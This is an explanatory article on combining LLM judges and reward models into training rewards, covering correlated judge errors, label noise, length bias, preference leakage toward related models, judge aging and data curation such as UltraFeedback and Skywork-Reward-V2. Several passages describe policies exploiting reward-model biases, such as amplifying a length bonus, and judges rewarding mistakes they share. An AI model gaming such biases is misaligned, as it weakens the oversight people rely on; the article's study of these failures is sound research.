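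A judge with a different design can still make the same errors as LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted mark and writes no reasoning. They took 84 of its most confident errors on graded rubric criteria and compared each with the marks that three LLM judges had given the same response. In 96.0% of these comparisons, the LLM judge had given the same wrong mark. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each LLM judge gave that mark to other responses with the same criterion and correct answer. For a second classifier of this kind, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

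Some of these errors are debatable too. Where several people had rated the response, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Taking the median mark of one classifier and the three LLM judges was never significantly more accurate than using the best of the four, and this practical result is harder to dismiss.

### The number depends on what is measured

Counting verdicts as right or wrong discards information. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three answers. A judge that picks the second answer and one that picks the third are both simply wrong, although they depart from human opinion in different directions. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, therefore measured one panel in three ways, on the same three language-inference datasets:

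| What the effective number compares | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong verdicts | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Closeness to the human split | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Diversity of the judges' deviations | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first row uses Kohli's formula. The panel has 32 judges instead of nine, including much newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but it still amounts to about two independent votes.

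The second row gives the number of randomly chosen people whose votes would come equally close to the full human split:

$$\nu = \frac{\text{average of } \big(1 - \lVert h \rVert^2\big)}{\text{average of } \lVert p - h \rVert^2}$$

Here h is the human vote shares on an item and p is the panel's. The numerator is the expected squared distance between one random person's vote and h, and averaging the votes of m people makes that distance m times smaller. With the 60–30–10 split, the numerator is 0.54. A panel that votes unanimously for the most popular answer has a squared distance of 0.26, so it is equivalent to 2.1 people. A panel that splits 80–20–0 has a squared distance of 0.06, so it is equivalent to nine. Both panels choose the same answer, but the second shows much more accurately how divided people are.

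The third row measures the variety in the judges' deviations from the human split. It replaces the mean correlation in Kish's formula with the mean squared similarity between pairs of judges, then converts the result into a number of random people with the same diversity. Squaring shrinks the similarities, for example from 0.4 to 0.16, which almost automatically makes the figure larger. It also removes any record of whether two judges deviate in the same or opposite directions, and the calculation ignores the size of the deviations. A panel can therefore become more diverse while moving further from human opinion. Li and colleagues ranked panels of equal size by diversity and by closeness to human opinion. The two rankings were almost the same on MNLI, with correlations of at least 0.96, but quite different on AlphaNLI, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.42.

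A developer should pick the measure that matches the reward. The first row is relevant if the panel's majority verdict becomes the label, and the second is more relevant if a reward model learns from the panel's vote shares. The third is mainly useful for finding redundant members. On the second measure, adding any number of judges similar to the existing ones would raise the figures no higher than 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66.

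### Choosing members that differ

Choosing a different mix of judges might help even if adding more doesn't. Li and colleagues evaluated every possible panel of five and of seven judges from their pool of 32, on the three datasets and on a set of 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity. They compared each panel with the obvious choice, the five or seven most accurate judges. For both panel sizes on all four datasets, some other panel was more accurate and more diverse.

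Small changes to a panel were enough to make it both more diverse and more accurate. The researchers started with a panel of the most accurate judges, considered every panel that differed from it by one or two members, and kept the most diverse one that was also more accurate. Diversity rose by between 24.8% and 56.0%, and accuracy by between 0.10 and 1.10 percentage points. On SNLI, the accuracy of a panel of seven rose from 85.9% to 87.0%, and its diversity from 2.8 to 4.2. The judges removed were among the six most accurate in the pool and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, so the strongest judges were evidently making much the same judgements.

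The accuracy gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues scored the panels on the same 1,000 items they had used to choose them, and each search covered thousands of candidates. A gain of 0.1 percentage points amounts to one item. The increases in diversity are much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

The procedure also needs many human labels. Li and colleagues had 100 labels for each language-inference item. When they estimated the human split on MNLI from five labels per item, the panel's measured diversity fell from 4.24 to 3.35, although the judges' answers had not changed. Error correlations require fewer labels because they need only one trusted answer per item, and Kohli found that the effective number stabilized after about 200 items. A team could therefore check for redundant judges with a few hundred trusted answers, then use a fresh set to confirm that the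 new panel is better.

### Why weights helped Weaver and not Kohli's panel

Kohli also tried to close the gap with better weights. The most successful stable method was Dawid-Skene, which estimates the judges' accuracies from their agreement with one another. It closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI, but on MNLI it did worse than a plain vote. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires labels, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. A method that used the correlations between the judges' errors closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but fell below the plain vote on AlphaNLI.

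Accuracy weights had so little effect on MNLI because the nine judges were similarly accurate. They were right between 64.4% and 71.8% of the time, so the largest weight was only about 11% bigger than the smallest. Even the five weakest judges together outweighed the four strongest, so the weights could change the outcome only when the vote was tied, which happened on 11 of 1,000 items.

Weaver, a system built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, had much more to gain from weights because its evaluators differed widely in quality. Good weights stop weak evaluators from outvoting much better ones.

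Weighting evaluators helps much less when they are similar in quality and share errors. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and no set of positive weights can recover a correct answer that no judge gave. Weights can still reduce the influence of duplicate evaluators, but the team has to estimate the correlations between evaluators, and those estimates can be unstable.

However, the 11% figure isn't a limit on every possible weighting. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI. Kohli used the correct labels to identify that judge, and a real team would also need them. A team with a few hundred labels should compare the panel with its best member before paying for the whole panel.

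### What a panel is still good for

Without labels, a team doesn't know which judge is best, and using a panel protects it from picking a bad one. The nine judges in Kohli's study averaged 67.5% on MNLI. The panel scored 72.0%, which is 4.5 points above the expected score of a judge picked at random. In this sense, a panel can replace some of the labels used to weight judges, even if it does no better than the judge those labels would have identified as best.

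Weak judges can also improve estimates of uncertainty. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and another 60%, with independent errors. The weaker judge should never overrule the stronger one, but the stronger judge is right 93% of the time when the two agree and 86% when they disagree. A developer could use that difference to soften the reward or to decide which comparisons to send to people.

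Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, states the general result. If S is a panel and T is the same panel with extra judges, then

$$H(Y \mid X_T) \le H(Y \mid X_S)$$

where Y is the correct answer, X is the panel's votes and H is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. Extra votes can't increase the uncertainty, because an ideal calculation could always ignore them. It could even use a judge that is right only 30% of the time, by reversing its votes. The guarantee requires exact knowledge of how votes relate to correct answers. With few labels, errors in estimating that relationship can outweigh what a weak judge adds.

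The paper's experiments are poor evidence that the benefit occurs in practice. On one benchmark, calibration raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. Rescaling a vote share can't raise accuracy that much, but a calibrator could reach 100% without using the votes if the correct response always had the same label.

### Asking one judge several times

An LLM judge can give the same response different scores on different calls. Averaging several calls reduces this random noise without new labels or a second model. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four responses from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the correct one scores higher than the other three. They used 1,753 prompts and switched off the models' extended reasoning.

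| Judge | One call | Eight calls | Eight calls and a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 84.8% | 85.8% |

The criterion is one sentence, chosen to suit the prompt's category, that tells the judge what to focus on, such as factual accuracy. Lail and Markham describe the top score of 85.8% as a gain of 13.5 points, but they compare it with a single call to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.4, eight calls added 9.8 points, and the first three gave about 70% of the benefit.

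Much of that gain came from breaking ties, which count as failures. With whole-number scores, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of prompts after one call and 4.5% after eight. If every tie was between the correct response and one other, breaking ties at random would give about 82% for one call and 84% for eight. Averaging is still useful for training, because equal scores provide no signal for favouring one response over another.

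Repeated calls can't remove a judge's consistent mistakes. Suppose that a score's error has three unrelated parts: one shared by all the judges, with variance s; one peculiar to the judge, with variance j; and one that changes with every call, with variance c. With k judges and r calls to each, the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var} = s + \frac{j}{k} + \frac{c}{k\,r}$$

If s is 0.4 and the other two variances are 0.3 each, one call to one judge has a variance of 1. Eight calls to that judge reduce it to 0.74, while one call to each of eight judges reduces it to 0.475. Adding calls to a single judge cannot reduce the variance below 0.7, and the limit for adding judges of the same kind is 0.4.

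## How the evaluators' own training data shapes the reward

Adding evaluators can't remove the errors they share, and many of those errors come from their training data. A wrong label changes what an evaluator learns, which changes its score, the combined reward, and then what the policy learns. How much of the error reaches the policy depends mainly on whether the labels are wrong at random or in a pattern.

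### Random mistakes

Suppose a share P of raters prefer response A to response B, and accidents flip each label with probability e. A label for A is then either an unflipped vote for A or a flipped vote for B:

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

With a flip rate e of 0.25, a 90% preference shows up as 70%, and an even split stays even. As long as e is below one half, the more popular response still wins. Flips also change every response's average win rate by the same linear function, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough labels still ranks the responses in the same order.

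Flipped labels move a reward model's scores closer together. If 25% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 90% is observed as 70%, and the score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. The observed preference can't exceed 75%, a gap of 1.1, however lopsided the true preference is. A reward model trained on noisy labels therefore counts for less in a plain average. This lower weight is unintended but fairly sensible, since the model's ranking is probably less reliable too. Standardising the scores before averaging undoes the lower weighting.

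Noise also raises the number of labels a team needs. To recover P, the team subtracts e from the observed share and divides by 1 − 2e, which magnifies the sampling error. With n labels, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{P_{\text{observed}}\,(1-P_{\text{observed}})}{n\,(1-2e)^2}$$

When preferences are split almost evenly, the numerator is about one quarter with or without flips. Matching the precision of unflipped labels then takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. The increase is larger when preferences are lopsided. For a true preference of 90%, a flip rate of 25% multiplies the number of labels needed by about nine.

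A panel can also average out random mistakes in the labels, but only if its members were trained on different labels. If five reward models are trained on the same dataset, a random mistake in its labels can become an error they all share.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Flips do more damage when they depend on the responses. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the shorter of two responses, but all the raters are in a hurry. Those who prefer the shorter response mistakenly choose the longer one 40% of the time, while those who prefer the longer one make the opposite mistake only 10% of the time. The shorter response then gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of the labels and loses. The overall flip rate is 28%, close to the earlier example, but here collecting more labels makes the reward model more likely to wrongly score the longer response higher.

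Averaging several models doesn't help either. Suppose each reward model makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 on each response, and all of them add a bonus of 0.5 for length:

| Models averaged | Independent error | Bonus for length | How often the longer of two equally good responses wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 94% |

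The last column assumes normally distributed errors. The larger panel is more accurate overall but also more consistently biased, because averaging removes the noise that partly hid the length bonus.

The policy then turns this small bonus into a habit. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal end point of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

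where π(y) is the probability of response y, r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. At β = 4, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a long response by 7.4. A policy that wrote long responses half the time would write them 88% of the time, with no gain in quality. Training amplifies the independent errors as well, but these favour different responses on different prompts and don't push the policy towards one style.

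*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared response lengths in six preference datasets. In three datasets about helpfulness, the preferred response was the longer one in 56% to 59% of comparisons. In three about harmlessness, it was the longer one in 34% to 43%. The labels may still be correct, since longer answers may often be more helpful and short refusals safer. But a reward model can learn length as a shortcut from either kind of data, and models trained on the same dataset are likely to learn the same shortcut.

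### The same labels in many models

UltraFeedback, the large dataset judged by GPT-4, had a more obvious fault. Some preferred responses had the top score of 10 but a very negative written critique. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, noticed this while reading some of the highest-scoring preferred responses. It soon found hundreds of these cases, later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples, and saw the same mismatch in the data used to train Zephyr, an open chatbot.

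Two thousand errors at the extremes can have a large effect on training, even in a dataset this size. Suppose a reward model already scores a good response 4 points above a terrible one. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a label that wrongly favours the terrible response then produces a gradient on that gap 55 times as large as a correct label does. Argilla found the errors by reading examples. Comparing reward models trained on the uncorrected data would be a poor way to find them, because the models all learned from the same wrong labels and may well make the same mistakes.

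While working on a fix, Argilla stopped using the critique scores and chose the preferred response by the average of GPT-4's separate ratings. This changed the preferred response in about half the comparisons, according to dvilasuero, who edited the description of the resulting model, Notus. That is far more than 2,000 errors could explain, so most of the changes must come from the new rule. The figure doesn't show which rule is closer to what people want.

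*Helpful or Safe?* points out a related problem with a widely used version of UltraFeedback. The raw labels rate helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, but this version reduces them to one winner per prompt. When helpfulness conflicts with safety, the choice of winner has to favor one over the other. A developer who averages five reward models trained on this version counts that choice five times.

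### What the base model contributes

Reward models can share errors even if they share no preference labels, because they start as pretrained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading public reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

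Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than Llama-based models did, while Llama-based models ranked words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", higher. On average, the top 10 words for the Gemma group included 5 about relationships and none about individual goals, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama group. The preference reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The probabilities that the pretrained models gave these words differed in the same way before any preference training.

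To rule out differences in the preference data as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. In tests with different amounts of data, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both after that many. Another team's Gemma and Llama pair showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because its training method is designed to preserve the base model's internal representations.

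One-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot responses, and the measured effect was medium-sized. The study also has no human benchmark, so it shows that the two groups differ but not which is closer to people. A panel that mixes Gemma and Llama would probably fall between them, which is an improvement only if human opinion does too.

### Judges that favour their relatives

An LLM judge may favour a policy because the two are related. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of responses, then used the same three models to judge the students against one another. For each pair of judges, they measured how much better each one rated its own student than the other judge did:

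$$\text{leakage} = \frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar w}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = \frac{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

Here w is the win rate that a judge gives the student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the leakage is 20%. The reported score averages the leakage over the two students.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Both judges in the last pair could still be biased, because if they favor the same style, each would overrate the other's student as much as its own.

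For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the training data and how the student learned from it:

| What the student learned from | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Responses written by the judge | 23.6% |
| Responses written by a model that had learned from the judge's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Responses written by another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
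| Responses written by a model from another series in the judge's family | 2.8% |
| The judge's preference labels on existing responses | 5.2% |
| A few of the judge's responses shown as examples, with no training | −2.7% |

The fifth row is the closest to reward modelling, in which an AI model usually supplies the preference labels. Such labels seem to pass on much less of the judge's taste than the judge's own writing does. But that test trained the policy directly on the labels, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), without a separate reward model. Many policies also learn from AI-written responses before reinforcement learning starts, so a judge related to the model that wrote them may favour the policy's style from the first step.

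Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' responses, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Li and colleagues also tested remedies on comparisons labelled by people. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its own students' responses 17.8 percentage points more often than it made the opposite mistake. Changing the prompt didn't reduce this difference, but adjusting the judge's output with a held-out set cut it to 7.3 points. The same bias complicates Argilla's finding that Notus beat Zephyr on the AlpacaEval benchmark, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind Notus's training data and is also the judge in AlpacaEval.

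A judge can favour a model with no known family link if the two make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly should agree about 65% of the time if they are unrelated. If they agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28.

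Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

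The study is correlational, but it is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that judges accept answers that match their own mistakes. Such a judge rewards a policy trained against it for the mistakes they share.

### How judges age

Labels also lose value as models improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with difficult maths problems. Each item paired a right and a wrong solution from the same model. One training set came from weaker, mostly older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the other from stronger, mostly newer models that solved 42% to 50%. A judge scored a point only if it picked the right solution with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would earn 25%.

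The table gives results on new problems for the training recipe that combined imitation of good verdicts with DPO:

| Judge | Untrained, weaker / stronger responses | Trained on weaker responses, weaker / stronger responses | Trained on stronger responses, stronger responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% / 27.8% | 58.5% / 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% / 29.1% | 56.7% / 53.3% | 60.9% |
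| Mistral-24B | 40.8% / 38.0% | 71.4% / 65.2% | 71.1% |

All three judges trained on weaker responses did worse on stronger ones, by 3 to 6 points. But untrained judges also dropped by 3 to 5 points, so the decline is partly because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. The gain from retraining is a better measure of how outdated a judge is. It was 4.0 points for the Llama judge, 7.6 for Ministral and 5.9 for Mistral. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge, the gains were smaller, ranging from 1.3 to 4.4 points across all the recipes. With this recipe, the retrained judges lost at most 3 points on the weaker responses, so a team can usually replace an old judge outright.

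Updating an existing judge took less compute than training a new one, but it worked less well. Singh and colleagues trained DPO judges for one more pass on the stronger responses. Accuracy on those responses rose from 33.9% to 37.2% for Llama and from 65.4% to 66.1% for Mistral, and stayed at about 55% for Ministral. Training from scratch on the stronger responses reached 40.9%, 69.7% and 59.2%. Starting again was therefore still about 4 points better for every judge, although the paper describes this advantage as largely disappearing.

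Judges did worse on new problems than on problems from their training set, even though the responses were new in both cases. The largest drop was from 81.3% to 71.1%, for Mistral-24B. The judge had probably learned some of the answers to particular problems, not just how to assess a solution.

Each maths training set held 70,000 comparisons, which a program could label because the correct answers were known. For open-ended writing, keeping a judge up to date would require new preference labels from people or another model.

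### Labels from a weaker model

A team can reduce the number of new human labels it needs by training a small reward model on the labels it already has, using that model to label more comparisons, and training a larger model on those new labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong training. The larger model, the student, can become better than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes look random to it, because the labels still favor the right order on average and the student can learn that order from enough of them. But the student also learns any mistakes that follow a pattern it can detect.

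Goel and colleagues tested 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 language tasks. The teachers averaged 79.2% accuracy. The students started at 75.1% and reached 82.5% after training on the teachers' labels, or 86.3% after training on the true answers. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's, although the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. A team choosing a model to write labels should therefore look for one that differs from the student, as it would when choosing panel members.

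A further difficulty is that reward models have to score unfamiliar prompts and responses. Le and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher on half of a dataset and had it label the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student. They then tested both models on that dataset and, with no further training, on two others about helpfulness:

| Trained on | Tested on | Teacher | Student | Larger model trained on the dataset's own labels |
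|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Helpful | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 64.3% | 68.9% | 67.8% |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 65.5% | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
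| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 64.5% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 62.1% | 62.7% | 64.7% |

The student beat its teacher in every row, and on Anthropic Helpful it matched the model trained on the original human labels. But training on a different dataset reduced accuracy far more than using the teacher's labels did. The larger model trained on HelpSteer3's human labels was right on only 61.0% of Anthropic Helpful, while the one trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels reached 72.6%.

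Le and colleagues ran 24 such transfers, including some with Qwen models and some with harmlessness data. On average, the student scored 6.4 points below a model trained on the target dataset's own labels. Training the larger model on the source dataset's original labels instead of the teacher's still left a gap of 5.2 points, so that change would recover less than a fifth of the loss. Buying labels from the new domain therefore seems much more worthwhile than buying cleaner labels from the old one.

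Part of the gap may come from real differences between the datasets' standards. HelpSteer3 reflects people's standards, for example, while UltraFeedback reflects GPT-4's. The preferred responses in HelpSteer3 are also about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful. A reward model that learned one dataset's standards perfectly would still lose points on another.

Le and colleagues reduced the average gap from 6.4 to 5.5 points with a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of its pretrained base model. The method needs no extra labels and added about 14% to training time in one test, though it didn't help every transfer. It may have the drawback of also preserving the base model's values, because the reward models with a large gap between Gemma and Llama after 630,000 comparisons also came from a method that preserves the base model's representations.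 Le and colleagues measured accuracy on preference labels, which wouldn't show this.

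## Training a reward model on machine verdicts

A team that trains a reward model on a panel's combined verdicts pays for the panel only once, which costs far less than calling the panel throughout reinforcement learning. If the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons. With five judges each comparing every pair in both orders, that is 280 calls per prompt, or 28 million for 100,000 prompts. A trained reward model needs one call per response, or 800,000 in all. LLM judges can also be slow. In tests reported in *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026), GPT-5 with extended reasoning completed one comparison every ten seconds.

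A trained reward model also gives a smoother score. Five votes can split in only six ways, so many responses tie, and GRPO learns nothing from a tie. A single LLM judge can give a graded score without any training, however. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked a judge for a mark from 1 to 10 and weighted each mark by the probability that the judge gave it:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x)$$

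A judge that assigns 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8 gives an average score of 7.4. On a summarisation task, people preferred a policy trained directly on these scores to one trained through a reward model 60% of the time, with judges of the same size. This is possibly because a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also used language models directly as the reward, and found that extra judgements kept helping on hard prompts but mostly stopped helping on others. The main reason to use a separate reward model is therefore that it costs less.

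### From votes to labels

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect prompts and at least two responses to each, preferably from the policy that the reward will train.
2. Have every judge compare the responses, in both orders if the judges are LLMs.
3. Turn the votes into a label. A hard label records only the winner, while a soft label records a probability.
4. Drop the comparisons on which the panel is unsure, or send them to a better judge.
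5. Train the reward model on the labels.
6. Test it on human labels that played no part in the earlier steps.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that one response is preferred. The estimate can come from several people's votes, an LLM's scores or a set of reward models. With a target q for response A, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

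$$\text{loss} = -q\,\log\,\text{sigmoid}(\Delta) - (1-q)\,\log\,\text{sigmoid}(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(A) - r(B)$$

Suppose four of five judges prefer A. A hard label sets q to 1, and the vote share sets it to 0.8. The pull on the gap between the scores is q − sigmoid(Δ), where a positive number widens the gap:

| Current gap | Predicted preference for A | Pull from the hard label | Pull from the 0.8 target |
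|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 1.39 | 80% | +0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | +0.05 | −0.15 |

Training on the hard label always widens the gap, whereas training on the soft label widens it only up to 1.39 and narrows any larger gap. Using the soft label has the same effect as entering the five votes as five separate labels.

Hard labels also exaggerate agreement across many comparisons. If each judge independently prefers A 80% of the time, a majority of five prefers A 94% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority labels would learn a reward gap of 2.8, about twice the gap it would learn from the individual votes.

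The vote share isn't necessarily the right target either. A four-to-one vote gives a target of 0.8, but if each judge is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority in such a vote is right 96% of the time. Shared errors lower that figure, so a team needs human labels to find out how often people agree with the majority.

In practice, soft labels mainly protect against bad labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels and reversing the incorrect labels both reduced the harm from incorrect preferences, but that soft labels didn't help the reward model tell similar responses apart.

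Dropping uncertain comparisons in step 4 makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves the reward model with fewer close calls to learn from. Huang and colleagues kept the uncertain comparisons. They used short programs as the first judges and sent the comparisons that remained uncertain to an LLM. With small LLMs, accuracy usually peaked when 32% to 42% of comparisons went to the LLM, and the combination could be more accurate than the LLM alone. With one 7-billion-parameter LLM, it was 5 points more accurate and almost three times as fast.

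### Early AI feedback and UltraFeedback

In 2022, Anthropic trained a reward model for Constitutional AI on a mixture of human and AI preferences, but didn't compare the two kinds of label directly. Lee and colleagues made that comparison a year later. They had Google's PaLM 2 judge each pair of responses in both orders, averaged the two probabilities into a soft label, and trained a smaller reward model on these labels. They trained a second reward model on human labels for the same datasets.

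| Judged by people | Policy trained with AI labels | Policy trained with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless responses | 88% | 76% |

Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two did not improve on human labels alone, though they tried only one way of combining them.

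*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a much wider range of prompts. It took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and collected responses to each from four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then marked every response from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four responses at once, followed a written description of each mark, and explained its marks. The average of a response's four marks became its score, and the scores gave about 340,000 comparisons. Because one model gives all four marks, any fault in its judgments can affect all of them.

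Cui and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on comparisons labelled by people:

| Accuracy | Trained on UltraFeedback alone | With three human-feedback datasets added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% |

The added data came from the first three sources, where accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points, compared with only 0.1 on WebGPT. The reward model seems to have learned the standards of those datasets from the human labels, with hardly any general improvement in judgement.

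Replacing the average of the four marks with GPT-4's single overall mark lowered accuracy on WebGPT from 65.2% to 62.0%. Asking narrower questions may have helped, but wrong scores may also explain the difference, because the overall mark came from the critiques in which Argilla later found such errors.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project used human labels to guide the machines. Liu and colleagues started from 40 million public comparisons, more than 99% of which contained text written by LLMs. They worked in two stages:

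| Part of the data | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Starting set | 80,000 |
| First stage, with people and LLMs | Under 1 million |
| Fully verified by people in the first stage | Under 500,000 |
| Second stage, with no new human labels | The rest of the 40 million |
| Kept for the main reward models | 26 million |

In the first stage, an LLM described each comparison: the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to judge it. Annotators checked a portion of the comparisons against these notes. The team then repeated a cycle eight times. It trained a reward model on the machine-labelled comparisons and tested it on the human-verified ones. For each mistake, it retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled comparisons. For a correct answer it retrieved fewer, depending on the reward model's confidence p in that answer:

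$$k = \lceil 8\,(1-p) \rceil$$

An answer with 70% confidence added up to three comparisons, and an answer with 95% confidence added one. A panel of LLMs labelled these comparisons, with up to eight similar human-verified comparisons in the prompt as examples, so each human label could influence many machine labels where the reward model was weak.

The retrieved examples raised the LLMs' agreement with the verified labels from 75% without human guidance to 93% on objective comparisons, and from 63% to 84% on subjective ones. People working without LLM tools matched the labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. The examples and the test labels came from the same annotation process, so part of the gain may come from following this team's rules more closely.

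The second stage used a separate reward model trained only on the human-verified data. A comparison stayed in the dataset if its original label matched the verdict of this model and that of either the LLM panel or the best reward model from the first stage. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. With two older public reward models as the filter, those figures were only 71% and 60%, no better than with the stronger of the two alone.

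An experiment on an early version of the data shows how much the human labels contributed. The scores are benchmark averages after eight rounds:

| Curation | Rejected comparisons dropped | Rejected comparisons reversed and added back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | – |
| LLMs and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| People, and LLMs guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing the rejected labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. A panel has to be quite accurate before its rejections can be used as labels for the other response. The last row also includes the human-verified comparisons, so guiding the LLMs doesn't account for the whole difference.

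The quality of the human work also mattered. Annotators raised the score from 71.0 by 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had the LLM's notes, and by 3.2 when they had search engines and LLM assistants as well. They remained responsible for the final judgement, but "human-verified" here means verified by people with a lot of machine help.

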